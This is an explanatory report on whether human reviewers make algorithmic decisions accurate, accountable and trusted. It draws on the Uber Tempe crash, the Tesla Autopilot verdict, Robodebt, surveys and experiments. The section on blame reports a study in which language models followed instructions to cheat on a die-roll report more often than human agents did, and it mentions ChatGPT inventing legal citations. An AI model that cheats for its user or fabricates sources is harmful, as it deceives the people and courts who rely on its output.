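California has a narrower rule already in force. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

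The law specifically protects patients against refusals, and an insurer can still use software to approve a request immediately. This makes sense if a wrongful refusal is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. The benefits agency could likewise require an officer for every accusation but not for every claim that the model clears.

The California law gives the reviewer authority and specifies the information they must consider. That makes it easier to enforce than a duty to remain aware of a bias, because an inspector can check whether the physician opened the patient's record. But like Article 14, it sets no minimum review time. A physician might appear to comply, according to the log, by opening each record for a few seconds without considering its contents.

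### Green's objection

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that reviewers mostly don't have.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions do little where a person already makes the final decision, as in courts and child welfare. Discretion helps only if people override the algorithm in the right cases, and Green cites studies in which they mostly overrode it in the wrong ones. No policy that calls for meaningful human input defines it precisely, but Green finds three requirements in these policies: reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. He objects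 that freedom to disagree is already common and hasn't improved results, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists even after training.

The field evidence described earlier supports much of this, including the finding that bail judges' overrides made results worse on average. But it doesn't support the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. German radiologists found more than 200 cancers after reconsidering scans they had first judged normal, and a Wisconsin judge did better than the risk score. Green himself mentions that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. Still, a law that requires human review everywhere will require it in many places where it doesn't work.

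Green's second objection is that having a human reviewer shields a bad system from criticism. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics attacked it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is pointless, while the errors of one that is allowed to remain a concern despite the judge's discretion.

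These examples show how officials can use a reviewer to deflect criticism. They don't show how often agencies would have rejected a tool if they couldn't promise human review, which we would need to know to judge how much harm the promise does. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. This is persuasive for mass surveillance, which critics would reject even if it made no mistakes. It is much less persuasive when a tool's only fault is its errors, because a reviewer who corrected them would rightly make the tool more acceptable.

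Green would keep people involved but require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency should rely mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make results worse. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should decide by default, and use the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body, as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do before they adopt surveillance technology.

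This would put the burden of proof on the agency, where it probably belongs. But it would be slow, because an agency that replaced its model every few months would need new experiments each time. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests on ordinary people. These would be quicker but would have the limits described earlier.

### Giving the reviewer a defined job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price share many of Green's worries but draw a different lesson. In their view, legislators add a person who is supposed to do well what machines do badly, and forget that the combination will have problems of its own. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They recommend that lawmakers decide which of the nine roles the person should play, and then regulate the whole system so that someone can play it.

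What the benefits agency would have to provide depends heavily on the officer's role. An officer whose job is to correct errors needs the evidence, enough time and some way to find out which past decisions were wrong. An officer who is there out of respect for claimants needs to talk to them, and the agency shouldn't judge that officer by the error rate alone. An officer who has to take over when the software fails needs regular practice without it. If the agency wants an officer mainly to take the blame, stating this in the job description would at least make the role clear to everyone.

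Crootof and colleagues take some of their lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have long dealt with people and machines together. American railway law limits how long train crews may work, because a tired driver is dangerous even with full authority over the train. A similar limit on the number of claims each officer handles would fill a gap in Article 14.

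This answers part of Green's objection. Many of the failures he cites involve reviewers who had several jobs and lacked the means to do any of them, so those failures don't prove that a reviewer with one clear job would fail. But a clear job doesn't guarantee success. The radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice had a clear task, training and plenty of information. A legislature that followed Crootof and colleagues would still need the kind of evidence Green asks for, at least when the reviewer's role is to correct errors.

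### Making the organisation answer

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered human review of individual outputs inadequate. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. In June the FSB began consulting on 12 "sound practices" for AI adoption, aimed at senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

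Banks and insurers had made a similar point to the Bank of England (2026) at three roundtables in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. These were the firms' views, not the Bank's, and the firms would save money if regulators asked for fewer reviewers. They could still be right about agents, which can take far more actions than anyone has time to approve.

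The main argument for this approach is that organisations control how the work is done. The agency chooses the model, sets the number of claims per officer and decides whether anyone will telephone the claimant. Clyde makes the same point about technology companies, whose reviewers take on responsibility for decisions but have no power over the system. Good oversight also needs knowledge that is spread across many people. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. An officer might learn from a colleague that the model often flags people who have been in hospital, and a developer could then correct it for everyone. Banks hasn't tested this theory.

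An organisation can also keep records that explain a decision, and can afford to pay for harm. Blaming it is harder, because a company can't feel guilt, and when many people each contribute a little to a bad result, each can point to the others. British financial law deals with this by making a named individual accountable in advance. Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, explains that under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, this person is legally accountable for outcomes in their area however the firm produces them, so they don't have to be in the loop to be answerable.

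But the responsibility gap can reappear among senior managers. A regulator can't fairly punish a manager for every bad result, so under British law a senior manager's liability depends on whether they took reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that the regime does not fully address AI tools that can increasingly make decisions by themselves. Nobody yet knows exactly what steps are reasonable for a system that may behave in ways its makers did not expect.

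Other regulators still want people close to the work. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported, in the same month as the British officials' remarks, that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee processes that AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks. The two positions are compatible. If the head of the benefits agency answers for the whole process, hiring reviewers is one precaution they can take, and they have a reason to find out whether it works. Unlike a head who had only hired reviewers, one who had also planted false accusations in the queue and found that reviewers caught 40% of them could show a court how well the review worked and what else the agency had done about the other 60%.

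## Case reports and experiments on blame: does a person in the loop make anyone accountable?

After a system with a person in the loop causes harm, someone may explain what happened, take the blame, pay, or change the system to prevent similar harm. Case reports show who did each of these things. They can't show how often people prevent harm, because cases such as a safety driver noticing a pedestrian in time usually go unreported.

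### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which put her "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

The fullest account is a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The NTSB investigates American crashes to prevent more of them, and does not assign legal blame. The report's timeline combines the car's data with video of the operator.

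| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in its path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
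| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in its path and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is still travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its label for her changed, it discarded its record of where she had been and tracked her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

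Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. The pause gave the software time to check the danger, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely, and by then it no longer could.

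Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

A television show was streaming to Vasquez's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such use. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).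 The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of risk and of its operators as a contributing cause. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. From those they did watch, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that an operator alone in a car that mostly drove itself would stop paying attention. The NTSB added that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer.

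*Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that in March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, but the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

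### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Elish developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring fault unrepaired for weeks.

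The blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators had no way to see the malfunction, and almost two years passed between the first overdose and the first publicity. By then, the fault had already been attributed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the days after a dramatic accident, before anyone has investigated. In Tempe, for example, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

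Vasquez fits the idea only in part, because she had a clear view of the road and the authority to brake, which gave her meaningful control. The idea better describes how the blame was divided, since only she was prosecuted even though Uber had chosen the braking rules, the single operator and the lack of supervision. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and picked accidents that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is.

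Uber made the changes that would have saved Herzberg. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber resumed testing with these changes in December 2018, more than four years before Vasquez pleaded guilty, so her conviction can't have prompted them.

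### A jury that divided the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but the judge ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The judge also let the jury consider the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because the warnings might be hard to find in a manual that owners read on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal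 Model S Crash*).

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla's total of $243 million was out of proportion to its share of the responsibility. McGee had already settled with the victims.

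Tesla may end up paying less. Michigan Public (2025) reported Tesla's position that a pre-trial agreement caps the punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, for a total of $172 million. The plaintiffs read the agreement differently. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting it in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

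One verdict doesn't establish that juries will assign blame beyond the driver. In 2023, the jury in the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot sided with Tesla (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander. It also describes a 2016 Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. That statement comes close to describing a moral crumple zone, although the video was meant to show off the car.

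Most such lawsuits never reach a jury. Tesla settled another in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family, but it usually leaves the public without an explanation.

### Robodebt: debts that no officer checked

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed the human reviewer and calculated welfare debts with simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency compared people's reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

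Suppose someone earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns 500 dollars to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing, so the claimant appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Before Robodebt, an officer would usually have looked into the mismatch and could have asked the employer for the actual dates. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find old payslips and prove the government wrong themselves.

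The Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in the settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

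Removing the officers made it possible to send far more debt notices, but it was not the only cause of the harm. An officer who merely confirmed the averaged figure would have approved the same false debts. Many people could also have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that debts based on averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, explained in its *Report* how officials and ministers had let the scheme continue. In 2024, more than four years after the scheme ended, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times.

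### Lawyers who signed

Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, even when AI helped write it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them when challenged. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate.

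Blaming a lawyer for a bad citation is much fairer than prosecuting an operator who has seconds to react. A lawyer can look up the citation in a few minutes, knows how to read the case and can delete the citation from the brief, so responsibility is clear.

Yet the errors continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. It grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to 509 by early November, or more than two a day, though some of the added decisions were older. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and removed them from an Alabama case. She argued that if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

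The growing count doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect. Many more people were using AI to write filings in 2025 than in 2023, so the share of those filings with invented citations may have fallen even as the number rose. Many of the cases also involve people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. Measuring deterrence would require checking random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicised penalty. The count does show that having a named, competent and punishable person doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the citations.

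| | Who explained | Who took the blame | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Crash investigators, using the car's data | The operator, in criminal court | Uber, in a settlement |
| Benavides | Witnesses and experts at a trial | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%) | The driver, in a settlement, and Tesla if the verdict stands |
| Robodebt | A public inquiry | Officials and ministers | The government |
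| Invented citations | The lawyers, when judges demanded it | The lawyers | Usually the lawyers or their firms |

The last row is the only case in which the person who approved the machine's output provided the explanation. That was possible because the error was easy to understand once someone noticed it. Vasquez could not have explained why the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg.

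### How people divide blame

Unlike a court case, an experiment can change one fact about an accident and keep the rest the same. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

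When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, for example when the machine failed to avoid the pedestrian and the person failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less. Elish described this pattern, and in the experiment it appeared without press coverage to encourage it. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers, and that national safety rules might be needed. The Benavides jury did give the driver the larger share of the blame, but it also imposed punitive damages, which participants in the experiment could not award.

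In medicine, a machine's advice can increase the blame a reviewer gets for a mistake. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had about 1,300 American adults act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the share without AI.

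So the radiologist risked more by overriding a correct AI than they gained by agreeing with a wrong one. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful flags, which would spare some patients a missed diagnosis and send others for needless tests. A patient's lawyer would look for records like the alerts that radiologists rejected in the German screening study. Jurors in the experiment were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain-bleed case, so hospitals could somewhat reduce the pressure to accept doubtful flags by publishing error rates.

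Participants in both studies read a short description and gave an opinion. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, discuss the case for hours or days and know that their verdict will cost someone money. The experiments are therefore better evidence of people's first reactions than of what courts will decide. First reactions still matter, because a radiologist who fears a lawsuit acts on a guess about how a jury would react, long before any trial.

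### Does blame make people careful?

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people check a machine more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Students carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Some students expected to justify their overall performance, others expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions, their speed of response or how well they tracked a target, and the rest did not have to justify anything.

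Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making students accountable for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors. This makes sense, since checking the aid takes time and doesn't improve a tracking score.

It therefore matters more what officers at the benefits agency are accountable for than whether their names are on the form. If supervisors judge officers by claims processed per hour, making them more accountable may only make them work faster.

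Professionals may also respond differently from students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave 25 airline pilots a similar test, and telling them they were accountable made no detectable difference. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An experimenter's warning may also add little for pilots, who can already lose their licences and sometimes their lives if they make mistakes. Pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

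People who instruct a machine can also use it to distance themselves from what it does. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it. Fewer than one in six were honest when they only set a goal for the machine, on a scale from accuracy to profit.

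All these participants controlled the outcome, and a person who asks for maximum profit can guess how the machine will get it, but they never had to type the lie themselves. A manager who tells a fraud model to recover as much money as possible is in much the same position, and may feel less responsible for the false accusations than an officer who has to write each one. Requiring people to spell out what the machine may do would probably help more than adding an approval step at the end.

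The same research gives a better reason to have a person carry out the instructions. When Köbis and colleagues instructed human agents and language models to cheat, the models obeyed much more often, though they did so less when specifically prohibited from cheating. Newer models may refuse more often. An officer who thinks an instruction is wrong can refuse it, report it or resign, and the agency can't prevent that by changing a setting.

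### What the agency gets from a signature

Having an officer sign every accusation would give the agency someone to blame but would make little difference to who pays. The blame would be fair only if the officer had been able to check, as the lawyers were.

Officers might be more careful if they had to justify their accuracy and had time to improve it. To get an explanation, the claimant would need a record of what the model flagged, what the officer saw and why the officer agreed. Investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the Tempe crash because the car had kept such a record, including a video of the person who was supposed to be watching.

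## Surveys and experiments on trust: does a human in the loop earn it?

Three groups may trust or distrust the benefits agency's fraud model. The officers who use it see its output all day and can learn something about where it fails. A claimant sees a single decision, has a lot to lose and can't inspect the model. Most members of the public never deal with it, but they vote for the politicians who decide whether to keep it.

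The human in the loop also differs between these groups. For claimants and voters, it is a stranger who is supposed to check the machine, while an officer is in the loop herself and so has some control. Evidence that people like having control over a machine therefore doesn't show that they trust a machine that someone else controls.

### Saying, relying and deserving

In 2004, Lee and See defined trust in automation as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Many researchers still use this definition. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably".

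How much people rely on a system can differ from how much they say they trust it. An officer with a long queue may accept every flag from a model she thinks is poor, while another may praise the model and still check everything. Scharowski, in a University of Basel dissertation, stresses this distinction between trust and behavioural measures of reliance. Neither reported trust nor reliance shows whether the system deserves trust, which depends on how often it is wrong and how bad its mistakes are.

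Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Suppose the fraud model is right about 95% of employees' claims and 65% of self-employed people's claims, and that half the claims come from each group. An officer who is 80% confident in every output has the right level of trust on average, but her trust isn't calibrated. She will check employees' claims too much and self-employed people's claims too little.

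People can trust algorithms too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong outputs. Algorithm aversion makes them reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. If a human in the loop reduces algorithm aversion, that is useful when the algorithm is good but may be harmful when it is bad.

### What the public wants

A large majority of Americans want a person involved in medical decisions, even if the machine is more accurate. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% would prefer to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone.

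Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. But respondents were told only that the AI was more accurate than a human, not that it was more accurate than an AI and a human together. Someone who trusted the AI could reasonably expect a second reader to catch a few more mistakes. The 14% who chose the human alone are harder to explain this way, since they picked the option described as less accurate.

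For other decisions, putting a human in charge makes AI acceptable to some people but far from all. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would let it assist without making the final decision (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). But 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, said that nobody should use AI for it at all. Adding a human reviewer would presumably not satisfy them.

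Wording matters a lot in such surveys. When YouGov asked Americans about AI systems that make decisions or take actions, 18% said they would trust one at least somewhat, while 53% said they would not. The 18% is far higher than the 3% who would rely on AI alone for a scan, but YouGov's respondents couldn't choose to add a person.

Public acceptance can also fall while the technology improves. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. They asked about several kinds of decision and offered four levels of human control, from a human deciding without AI to an AI deciding alone. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

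If public acceptance had depended mainly on what AI could do, it should have risen over those 17 months. Still, people may have known so little about AI in 2022 that their earlier answers were too favorable. Two surveys also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events between them. Baumann and colleagues distinguish acceptance, which is being willing to use a technology or allow its use, from trust, which is one possible reason for accepting it. Someone might accept an AI because it is cheap, even though they distrust it, or reject one they trust because it would put a friend out of work.

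### Telling people that a human remains

Surveys show what people want but not whether a human reviewer changes their trust. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested this in an online experiment, published in 2021 in *Computers in Human Behavior*, on the use of AI to prepare care plans for people in Japan who need nursing care. Participants trusted the AI more when they were told that humans were still in the decision loop.

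This is direct evidence for the claim that designers and regulators make. However, the participants were only assured that a human would be involved. They didn't learn how often that person would find a mistake, and they had no experience with the system. The experiment therefore shows that promising human involvement can raise initial trust, but an agency could make the same promise even if its reviewers approved everything.

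People might want a human reviewer because a reviewer corrects mistakes, or because they think a person should decide whether or not it improves the result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate these motives in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs each of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied randomly in who decided, what rights applicants had and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

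| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| A human decides among applicants who pass AI screening, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
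| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

These job seekers valued having a human in charge about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. There was no sign that this preference was stronger for systems that made more errors, which suggests that they did not want the human mainly to correct errors. A human raised the chance of a system being chosen by 28.5 percentage points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% may not be real, because it was not significant under a different statistical model. The value they placed on an appeal also stayed almost the same across error rates, even though the purpose of an appeal is to correct wrongful rejections.

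Wang and colleagues suggest that people value such procedures partly because they express respect. They also mention that applicants may doubt whether an appeal would work in a system that makes many mistakes. The result on human involvement has another possible explanation. A job seeker who read that a human decides and that 30% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected could take the 30% as the error rate after the human had corrected what they could. The human would then have nothing left to fix, and a higher error rate might even suggest a worse human decision-maker.

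The top two rows of the table give more reason to doubt that people can tell useful review from useless review. When the AI screens first, the human never sees the applicants it rejects and so can't correct wrongful rejections. Yet this arrangement gained 25.7 points, nearly 90% as much as the one in which a human could see every application. The small preference for the better arrangement also did not grow with the error rate. The job seekers may not have thought about what the human in each arrangement could see, but most claimants who read "an officer was involved in this decision" won't think about it either.

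### Why people use what they say they distrust

Among the Americans Quinnipiac polled, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. An Ohio State survey of 1,007 adults in January 2026 found a similar gap in health care. Only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, but about 51% had made an important health decision with AI without consulting a professional, according to Becker's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (2026).

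People who use AI for their own health questions can object to a hospital's AI making a decision about them without being hypocritical. One explanation is that someone who asks a chatbot about a rash still decides whether to see a doctor, so in their own view there is already a human in the loop. According to the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 62% of respondents used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care.

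Many people also have little choice about whether AI is used. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans said they had little or no say over whether their healthcare provider used it. Many were also unsure whether it was used in their care, so they couldn't have acted on any preference for a human. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

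Survey questions also usually leave out the extra time and money that human involvement requires. A patient who wants both an AI and a radiologist to read her scan might change her mind if the radiologist's reading took three more weeks. Wang and colleagues presented their hiring procedures as free, gave no option to refuse both systems and asked only about hypothetical choices. Even so, 7.8% of their participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply to employers that use it. An employer who counts applications could think such applicants approve of AI hiring when they applied because they needed a job.

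To find out whether human review increases trust, the benefits agency should look at what claimants do as well as what they say. It could assign officers to review a random half of some low-risk decisions, tell claimants truthfully whether an officer had reviewed theirs, and compare how many in each group complain, appeal or fail to reply. Fewer complaints would show that claimants were more accepting of the decisions, but not that the decisions were better.

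### A little control goes a long way

The best-known experiments on operators' trust are in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In earlier work from 2015, they found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms made smaller mistakes than humans. They suspected that people disliked being unable to step in when an algorithm seemed wrong.

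In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real American high school students had ranked, from 1 to 100, on a maths test. Participants earned more for closer predictions. They knew nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 ranks on average. Among participants who had to choose between the model's unaltered predictions and their own unaided ones, only 32% chose the model. Among those who could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 ranks, 76% chose to use it.

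The amount of control hardly mattered. In another study, 71% of people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 ranks, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't change them at all. A limit of 2 ranks does almost nothing to correct a prediction that is off by 17, so people apparently wanted some say in the result, however small.

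Participants who could adjust the model also made better predictions on average, because more of them used it, not because of their adjustments. In a similar task about air travel, participants who could change 10 of the model's 20 predictions by any amount chose the model far more often than those who could change none, but did no better overall. Some of their changes were large and made the predictions worse.

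In a further study, people who had been able to adjust the model lost less satisfaction and confidence when they learned how far off their predictions had been. In the next round, 30% of them chose to rely on the model completely, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. This is good news for an organisation whose staff won't use an accurate model. But trust that responds less to bad results is also less well calibrated, and the same small amount of control might keep people using a model they ought to abandon.

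### When adjusting makes results worse

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same student-prediction task to 292 people in Switzerland. Participants chose between a statistical model's predictions and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the predictions they chose, while others could adjust them freely.

Even when people couldn't adjust its predictions, they chose the model 66% of the time, so there was no sign of algorithm aversion. Letting them adjust raised this share by 7 percentage points, but it also slightly increased the average error of the final predictions, from 17.4 to 18.0 ranks. Participants who could adjust were still more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

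Participants also changed the least accurate quarter of predictions less often than the rest (60% of the time, compared with 64%), and they made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that their participants failed as an "emergency brake".

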